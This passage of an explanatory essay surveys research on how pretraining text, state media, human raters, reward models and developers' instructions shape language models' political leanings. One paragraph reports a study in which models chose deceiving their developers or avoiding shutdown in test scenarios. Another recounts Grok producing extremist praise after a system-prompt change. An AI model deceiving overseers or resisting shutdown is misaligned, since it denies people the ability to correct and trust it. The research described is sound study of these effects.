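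The team then took 52,304 articles that exist both in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. They trained separate copies of the models further on one version or the other and repeated the conversations. Depending on the text, the advantage for left-leaning users could largely disappear or reverse. Because the subjects and the test were the same, the difference in text must have caused the difference in behaviour. This does not show that ordinary web text caused the original advantage, because these articles came after all the models' other training, and the text a model learns from last tends to have an outsized effect.

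Training from the beginning avoids that problem but takes a lot of computing time. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights, varying only the text about AI. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The test questions described situations in which an AI assistant could behave as its developers intended or do something they would not want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. After training on ordinary web text, the base model chose the unwanted action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text, lowered it to 9 per cent.

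The invented documents dealt with situations in the test questions, so the model might simply have learned the answers. Tice and colleagues therefore also tested it on a second set of questions for which they had written no documents, and the rate of bad choices fell from 40 to 6 per cent. The difference remained after both models had the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one with the added documents.

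The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. A similar quantity of documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate only from 45 to 51 per cent on the first set of questions and did not raise it on the second. After post-training, that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Text about a subject can clearly change what a model does, but the amount of text does not reliably predict the size or even the direction of the change.

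### State media, from web pages to answers

In both of those experiments, researchers chose the extra text. Waight, Yang and colleagues asked whether governments already influence models by shaping what people publish (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, 2026). They conducted six studies, five of them about China.

The first study looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl. It searched nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents for long runs of wording that matched either 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts or 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official doctrine. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched, which is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged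 from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread elsewhere.

Developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so the second study tested for memorised text. The team gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, but it is not by itself evidence about their opinions.

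The third study establishes a cause. The team took Llama 2 13B, which had originally been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its training on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages with the matching documents removed. They then gave every version the same English-language post-training and asked it in Chinese about Chinese politics. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

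All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect, so Chinese text in general cannot be the whole explanation. The effect also appeared when questions were asked in other languages, and was larger where the writing system overlapped with simplified Chinese, as in traditional Chinese and Japanese. Waight and colleagues caution that the result may not fully carry over to commercial models. They added the articles near the end of their model's training, when text has more influence, and they don't know how closely the experiment resembles what companies do. Companies may also filter out some of this material.

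The fourth and fifth studies compared commercial models' answers to the same question in Chinese and in English. In one test, nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, both shown in the same language to hide which was the translation. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. When a language model was the judge, the rate was higher for the larger models: 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus against 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o against 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. The pattern persisted with questions that real people had typed.

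Changing the language of the question changed the answer, but we can't tell from the audits which part of the training produced the difference. Patriotic writing by ordinary people, the absence of critics silenced by censors, and differences in post-training between languages could all contribute. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding for nine models and 24 political issues. Of the five prompting techniques tested, changing the language was particularly effective at shifting a model's stance. The paper takes this as a sign that pre-training text matters, but the same alternative explanations apply.

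The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's government and institutions more favourably in the national language than in English. This tendency did not appear in questions about the United States or China, so these languages do not simply produce more favourable answers about every country. The finding is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways, including how much their citizens publish online. The main audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on the newest models available at publication and got the same results.

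Together, the six studies make a stronger case than the political correlation in Ceron and colleagues' work, because the third provides a mechanism and the others find what that mechanism would predict. None of them compares a commercial model trained with the state's text to the same model trained without it, and only the companies could provide that comparison.

### Why a small share of the corpus can matter

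State media is a tiny part of the web. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a pair of open corpora built from Common Crawl, for pages from the websites of state-funded or state-run outlets, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, these made up between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of each crawl. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 per cent of the state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled in 2016, and from late 2024 the number from independent outlets fell several-fold as publishers blocked the programs that collect web text.

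The 93 per cent figure depends partly on Li and colleagues' decision to apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. That classification counts Voice of America and its sister stations, which account for many of the pages, as controlled, although they were classed as independent until 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises substantially, from 33 to 82 per cent.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in smaller languages. They supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian. Controlled outlets published about 60 per cent of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian. A high share does not necessarily mean propaganda, since the 7.7 per cent in the Nynorsk form of Norwegian came entirely from independent broadcasters. The "controlled" label also covers Radio Free Asia, an American-funded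 broadcaster with a Uyghur service, so a controlled outlet is not necessarily controlled by the government of the place where the language is spoken.

For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a share of only 0.2 per cent, compared with 1.64 per cent in CulturaX. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas Waight and colleagues also counted copies of the wording anywhere on the web. If only 12 per cent of the matching documents were on government or news sites, those documents would be about 0.2 per cent of the Chinese text in CulturaX. Blocking a list of official websites would therefore miss most of the copies.

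Suppose Chinese made up 5 per cent of a model's training text. At the rate found in CulturaX, state-coordinated wording would appear in about 0.08 per cent of the whole corpus. But in the much smaller body of Chinese text relevant to a question about a party leader, the share could be anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent. Similarly, the shipowners' influence depends on how much of the writing about the harbour levy is theirs. The political ratios in the table above don't show the balance on each topic. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A corpus with twice as many left-leaning documents overall could still contain mostly right-leaning text about guns.

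The text available on a single subject can be lopsided, as it is for Crimea, the peninsula that Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state media with 4,066 from Ukrainian state media. On most Crimea-related topics, Russian outlets supplied 95 per cent or more of the factual statements. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. Private newspapers and encyclopedias also write about Crimea in English, so English training data would include other accounts. Training data in a language with few private newspapers might not.

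Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most if it produces a critical mass of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. In a smaller study of childhood and other vaccination schedules across more than 59 countries, they found signs that public health agencies influence models' answers in much the same way as propaganda offices do.

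## How do human raters and reward models shape what a model prefers?

A model that learned about the harbour levy from the shipowners' sentences will call it "ruinous" four times out of five and "fair" the rest of the time. Its developers can try to change this with preference training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. This training often corrects only part of a leaning that came from the text, and it adds the leanings of the people who compared the answers.

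### From comparisons to an assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to raise the scores. In 85 per cent of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3.

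A reward model gives each answer a single number, and only the difference between two answers matters. If answer B scores d points more than answer A, the predicted chance that a rater picks B is

P(rater picks B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A gap of 0 means 50 per cent, 1 means 73 per cent, and 3 means 95 per cent. Training uses the same loss as in the admissions example, so if raters prefer "fair" to "ruinous" 73 per cent of the time, it pushes the gap between the two towards 1.

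Developers don't simply train the assistant towards the highest possible score. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and an assistant that pursues its scores too hard will end up exploiting its mistakes. They therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is the assistant as it was before this last step. (Researchers often call this the base model, although it has usually learned from example answers already.) If the training works perfectly, the result is

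trained probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β (beta) sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues attach their β to the penalty, so in their paper a large β has the opposite effect.

In the harbour example, "ruinous" starts with a probability of 0.8 and "fair" with 0.2, and "fair" scores one point higher. With β at 1, we multiply 0.2 by exp(1), or 2.72, which gives 0.54 against 0.8 for "ruinous". The assistant therefore still says "ruinous" about 60 per cent of the time (0.8/1.34), even though raters preferred "fair" almost three times out of four.

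The table gives the final share of "ruinous" for other starting points and values of β. Raters choose "ruinous" 27 per cent of the time in every case.

| Starting share of "ruinous" | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 12% | 1% |
| 80% | 60% | 35% | 3% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 40% |

The assistant reproduces the raters' split only if it starts with no leaning and β is 1. A low β preserves the starting model's leaning, while a high β can almost eliminate an answer that a quarter of raters preferred. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the case in the bottom row, where the starting model is split 99 to 1. It warns of "preference collapse", in which the trained model discards minority opinions altogether, and finds that switching from the usual penalty to others in the same mathematical family doesn't prevent this.

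A high β also gives more weight to the reward model's faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence.

### The reward model's own starting point

Developers rarely build a reward model from scratch. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model trained on the example answers and replaced its last layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a score. A language model's leanings could therefore affect the scores as well as the penalty. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens.

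Some of the team had earlier scored every item in a reward model's vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two reward models on the same comparisons, but the one built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

The new study tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. It used a psychologists' dictionary of words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). Each reward model ranked 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the questions asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher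 and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When they asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the models were not just scoring certain words highly regardless of the question. The effect size (Cohen's d) was between 0.40 and 0.43, a moderate difference that leaves a lot of overlap between the two families.

The full vocabulary search gave similar results. On average, the ten highest-scoring items included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. The Llama-based models thus favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones.

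The team also tested the models on words from a dictionary of moral terms. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. This result is harder to interpret because, for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. That looks more like a preference for the words than for the values.

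Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion weights, and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size might have explained the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that two language models of similar size, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to 82 of the dictionary's nouns. They found the same split between agency and communion, both before and after post-training.

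They also turned the formula round to ask what reward would change Gemma into Llama. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the answer for each word is the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities. That exaggerates words that neither model would ever say, so the team weighted it by the word's average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. A word that rises from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.44. A word that rises from one in ten million to one in ten thousand scores only 0.0003, although its probability grew a thousandfold. Of the 85,517 vocabulary items the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The team then made all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, using models with 1 to 70 billion weights. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in every pairing,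 and the gap generally grew with size. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the original result.

### How far more comparisons close the gap

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data can remove these leanings by training their own reward models from the two small language models, with the same settings and comparisons. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through, then stopped narrowing. Because only the starting models differed, the remaining gap must have come from them.

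The team repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but the quantity mattered. It took roughly 100,000 to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma, and even that was not enough for a third model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did. Reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly depending on whether they were built on Llama or Gemma. Those researchers used a method that preserves the starting model's ability to write, and it may have preserved that model's leanings too.

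Christian and colleagues conclude that preference training can't readily overcome the values a model acquires in pre-training, but their results are more mixed. The conclusion applies better to a small team adapting an open model with a few tens of thousands of comparisons than to a large company, which can easily collect 100,000. OpenAI's 33,000 prompts in 2022 yielded at least six pairs of answers each, or about 200,000 pairs, although pairs from the same prompt overlap so much that they are less informative than separate ones. Christian and colleagues are right that a small team also chooses values when it chooses between Llama and Gemma, usually on performance and cost.

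The experiment covers a narrow range of behaviour. The team's reward models had only 2 or 3 billion weights, and people seldom ask an assistant to name the greatest thing ever in one word. The earlier work did find similar patterns in replies several words long, but the team did not train assistants with the ten reward models and check how they discussed a policy or graded an essay. Deployed assistants are much larger and go through further training, so these results may not predict how they behave. The results do suggest one place to look for the cause of an older finding that reward models can lean politically even when developers train them on true statements.

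Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary use by testing assistants in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained eight, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two sets of comparisons and two training methods. The assistants read stories and chose what the speaker in each would say. In one story, a friend has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates at one star out of five. From the choices, the team estimated how much weight each assistant gave to being informative and to being kind.

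The Qwen-based assistants gave more weight to being informative than the Llama-based ones, whichever comparisons and method the team used. A dataset that emphasised harmlessness moved both families towards kindness but did not make them converge. The one exception was that one of the two methods brought all four of its assistants to about the same value on a measure of how informative or kind the speaker wants to appear. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, but each assistant went through the comparisons only once, so longer training might have closed more of the gap.

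### Raters and their instructions

OpenAI chose its 40 contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the soft cut-off was 75 per cent agreement with the researchers' labels. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and three-quarters were under 35.

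The instructions given to contractors also affected the model. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluation. They also told contractors to reward humility about what can be known, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say what would happen. A model that hedges like this might, as a judge, prefer a cautious argument to a correct one stated plainly.

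Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the contractors'. To check how much individual contractors mattered, they divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4 per cent of the time and those of contractors in the remaining group 69.6 per cent of the time, so one contractor's quirks made little difference. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test doesn't measure how well the reward models would predict anyone else's choices.

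To measure how groups differ, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings of answers to prompts about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 per cent more than white participants. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so a rater's group is a fairly weak predictor of their ratings.

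The team then trained seven small models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 3.5 percentage points. Models scored just under 5 points higher for emotional awareness when they were trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative raters, or from white rather than Black raters. However, GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and if its scoring is closer to white liberals' idea of emotional awareness, models trained on their ratings will score higher for that reason alone. The team found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but that check depends on who the experts were.

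### Averaging disagreement away

In the same study, raters gave the same answer different scores in 85 per cent of cases. A standard reward model reduces these scores to one number per answer. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always want blunt criticism of their work and 40 per cent always want gentle criticism. The reward model learns to score blunt answers higher by log(60/40), or about 0.4, the same gap it would learn if every rater chose bluntness 60 per cent of the time. If β is 5 and the assistant starts out equally likely to be blunt or gentle, it ends up blunt 88 per cent of the time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several views are valid, pooling them like this determines which ones the model can still learn.

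Ali and colleagues compared several ways of combining ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced measured toxicity by 24.2 points, averaging the ratings by 22.9, and taking a majority vote by 15.8. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 3.9. The stricter rules leave less data to train on, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because averaging also leaves only one rating per answer and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. The 8.4-point gap between majority voting and keeping every rating is more than twice the gap between men's and women's ratings. Developers who recruit a diverse panel could therefore lose much of its benefit by taking a majority vote.

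Some disagreement is only noise, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that the usual method assumes each rater has a preference to report. But some raters have only a weak preference that depends on how the question is asked, and others have none and click anyway. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that the same person may judge differently as working conditions change. Keeping every rating also keeps this noise. In 2022, OpenAI couldn't have told it apart from real differences of opinion, because it had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each to save money.

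### What authority should raters have?

Whether developers should average raters' conflicting judgements depends on why they are asking raters. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide the matter, as a representative sample of the public.

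Each reason calls for different raters and different treatment of their answers. If raters extend the developers' judgement, it makes sense to remove those who often disagree with the developers, as OpenAI did. If they provide evidence about whether a drug dose is correct, developers should choose people who know about medicine. If the question is whether a community finds a word offensive, the raters should resemble the community, and developers should treat disagreement among them as part of the answer. If raters have the authority to decide, they also have to be representative, and developers can't overrule them just because they disagree. Coyne would give raters this authority over political controversies, including whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer.

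Coyne mainly objects that developers mix these approaches without noticing. A company might screen out raters who disagree with its staff and describe the rest as representative of the public. It could then appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with the raters while keeping nearly all of the control. Instructions can cause confusion too, as when OpenAI asked contractors to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whether to apply their own standards, the company's or the public's.

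One objection to giving raters authority is that the company still picks the questions and decides how to combine the answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them to make decisions. The comparison holds only if the company doesn't interfere with the raters' decisions, and users have little way of checking whether it does.

Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and using suitable raters for each. For the water-filter proposal, engineers could assess whether the filter would work, and villagers who would use it could say whether they wanted one. Somebody would still have to decide how much each part counts towards the score, and Coyne accepts that this brings back the original choice between the developers' judgement, evidence and the authority of a representative group.

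## Do models reflect the views of the companies and governments behind them?

A company can give its model a view on purpose or without noticing. Suppose the owner of an AI company has money in shipping and wants its assistant to oppose a harbour levy. Engineers write this into the assistant's instructions, and it calls the levy "ruinous". A rival company has no stake in the levy but tells its raters to reward confident answers. Shipowners wrote about the levy more confidently than the mayor's office did, so the rival's assistant also calls it "ruinous". Nobody could tell from the answers alone which company intended this view. Finding out requires records, such as published instructions, technical papers or laws.

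Developers have five main ways to steer a model's views, and each can have effects that nobody planned.

| Means | What the developer controls | A possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data filters | The text the model learns from | Harmless text on the same subject disappears too |
| Written behaviour rules | The standard that raters and reward models apply | Whoever applies a word like "balanced" decides what it means |
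| Post-training examples | The answers the model imitates or learns to prefer | Opinions change on subjects the examples never mention |
| System instructions | The text the model receives before each conversation | A line about tone changes the content |
| Refusals | The questions that the model, or a filter around it, turns away | Neutral questions on the subject go unanswered |

Several parties can steer the same model. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a stack of instructions in which the model's developer sets rules that nobody else can override, the company building a product on the model adds its own, and the user's preferences come last. These parties often can't see each other's instructions. A slanted answer from a bank's chatbot could come from the bank's instructions rather than the developer's choices.

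### How 19 models described political figures

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models from different owners. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, mostly politicians and soldiers, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They avoided asking the models for their opinions because the answers to such questions change with the wording.

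The method had two stages. In an example from the team's 2024 preprint, the first prompt was "Tell me about Edward Snowden", the American contractor who leaked surveillance secrets. The team then opened a new conversation, showed the model its own description as something "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose from five options ranging from "very negative" to "very positive", and Claude chose "neutral". The team discarded descriptions that didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary, converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them over people who shared one of 61 political tags, such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union.

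The models' views of people varied with the language of the question. In English, French and Spanish, models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism. In Chinese, they were more favourable to China's supporters and harsher on its critics, and in Russian they favoured critics of the West.

The developer's region mattered in much the same way. Western models favoured figures associated with human rights and minority groups, while models from Arabic-speaking countries rated those figures relatively low. Russian models were more favourable to people associated with anti-imperialism and nationalisation. The contrast was clearest when both region and language differed. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The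 people the Chinese models rated much higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, while xAI's Grok preferred figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to central planning than Alibaba's. Buyl and colleagues suggest this is because Baidu serves the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad.

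These results are all relative. Suppose Western models give human rights activists an average of 0.80 and Chinese models give them 0.76. Both scores are favourable, but once the researchers subtract the overall average of 0.78, one group is at +0.02 and the other at −0.02, on opposite sides of the chart. Buyl and colleagues chose this approach because they don't believe there is a neutral position to measure from. The method shows the direction of a difference well, but readers can easily overestimate its size.

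Each model also rated its own descriptions. If two models wrote identical paragraphs about Snowden, and one rated its paragraph neutral and the other positive, the study would record different attitudes. Having one model rate all the descriptions would have separated how models write from how they rate, but that model's leanings would then have affected every score. The team collected the answers in November and December 2024 from models that companies have since replaced.

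### Intention or surroundings?

The paper's title attributes the models' views to their creators, but the study can't separate the creators' intentions from the influence of text in their region and language. For example, YandexGPT supported only Russian and English, so Russian text probably made up a larger share of its training data than of Claude's. A company that only wanted to serve Russian customers would have made the same choice. Buyl and colleagues write that they did not aim to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little.

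The comparisons within one country are more informative, because the language of the question and the maker's country stay the same. They show that something about the company matters, but this could be its choice of web pages, its raters or its owner's wishes. The developers of at least one model in the study stated their aim. They built Teuken, a small German model, to reflect European values better than models centred on English do. When questioned in French and Spanish, it was an outlier at the progressive end of the range.

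*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions to find out at what stage national leanings appear. The study used seven pairs of small open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each model read short scenarios about two countries. In one, a country shoots down the other's military aircraft after it enters its airspace. The model then chose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models generally answered the two questions consistently.

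The researchers measured preference in log-odds, where 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, close to neutral, while the post-trained version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1. During post-training, all three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, so six of the seven moved towards their maker's side. With only seven models, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. In a test that also used the sizes of the shifts, the chance was about one in 31.

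Qwen's preference also appeared with invented countries, where memorised facts about China's conduct can't explain it. It favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, over "Bretherland", which sounds English, while the French model Mistral did the reverse.

These scores come from the first letter of the model's answer. When Bladon and Bent had the post-trained models write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, many of the scores changed.

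| Model and maker | Answering at once | After explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | −2.77 | −3.27 |

When Qwen wrote an explanation before choosing, it picked China only about half the time. Its remaining preference showed in the probabilities, not in the final choices. Three of the four Chinese models leaned against China, two of them only slightly. The headline result for Qwen is therefore a poor guide to what a user would read in an ordinary conversation.

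The study's title is also too strong. As Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a base model may hold a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. Other researchers found political stances in base models, and Waight and colleagues made a model more favourable to China's government just by training it on more news articles. The earlier text may still have influenced the models in this study, even though post-training clearly changed how they answered.

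Alibaba may not have intended Qwen to favour China. Bladon and Bent say their data can't distinguish a deliberate goal from a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness. The results by subject don't settle the question. On average, Qwen favoured China about as strongly in routine disputes, such as those about airspace or trade, as in politically charged ones, which could suggest a side effect. But its preference was strongest in disputes about sovereignty, which a deliberate policy would probably cover. The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where deliberate control is most likely.

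### How different are rival models?

The similarity of rival models suggests that owners can't easily imprint their views on them. Ceron and colleagues found almost the same stances in the pre-training collections they examined, and models trained on different mixes of text had broadly similar stereotypes. When rival models from different countries judge an argument without being told who wrote it, they largely agree. Companies also train models on each other's outputs, which may make the models more alike.

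Buyl and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their method subtracts whatever the models have in common. Two models could agree about 95 of every 100 people and still differ about the other five in ways that match their owners' politics. Shared training text may therefore matter more than the owner for most questions, but the choice of model could determine whether a reader gets a sympathetic portrait of a Hong Kong activist.

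How much competing models differ also affects what governments should do. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, says that each effect may be small but the impact could be substantial because so many people will use these models. He compares AI to journalism, which can't be value-neutral and whose freedom democracies protect for that reason. He would have governments prevent AI monopolies rather than regulate the views models express. That works only if competing models offer different views. If they all learned from much the same text, there might be far fewer viewpoints than companies.

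### Two choices on the record

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, tried to keep Russian propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights that covers 34 European languages, including Russian. In *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues explain that Russian state-controlled media spread propaganda that pollutes the web and, through it, language models. They first removed websites on blacklists of domains linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which are banned in the EU. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material. This fits Waight and colleagues' finding that most copies of Chinese state wording appear outside official sites.

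The team then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic, using an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

Tilde explains its reason clearly and has made its method public, which is more than most companies do. But the second filter selects text by topic, not opinion. A Russian exile's report on the bombing of Kharkiv uses many of the same words as a state broadcaster's, so the filter could remove both. It could also remove a gay Russian's memoir along with an attack on gay people, because the two could share a cluster. The remaining data contains less propaganda, but also less Russian-language writing that contradicts it. The team applied the topic filter only to Russian, so the model could still learn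 about the war from its other 33 languages.

Elon Musk's company xAI steered its chatbot, Grok, through system instructions. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. In early July, it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction and apologised. In the apology, xAI blamed other instructions to Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

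Musk says the aim is an AI that seeks the truth and doesn't share what Musk sees as the political correctness of its rivals. Critics see an owner correcting answers that the owner dislikes. The measured effects were less tidy than either account suggests. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of its instructions, and found that by 11 July the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them, mostly about government and the economy. On about a third, mostly about social issues, the answers had moved to the left. (Buyl and colleagues tested Grok in 2024, so their results don't reflect these changes.)

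An instruction can change a model's politics within hours, but developers can't rely on it to produce the change they want. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve. Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, whichever countries were involved. This reduced its preference for China by 56 per cent when they asked who had acted more justifiably, and by 36 per cent when they asked who had acted less justifiably. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple debiasing prompts did little to stop models favouring one country's version of a historical event.

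### What governments require

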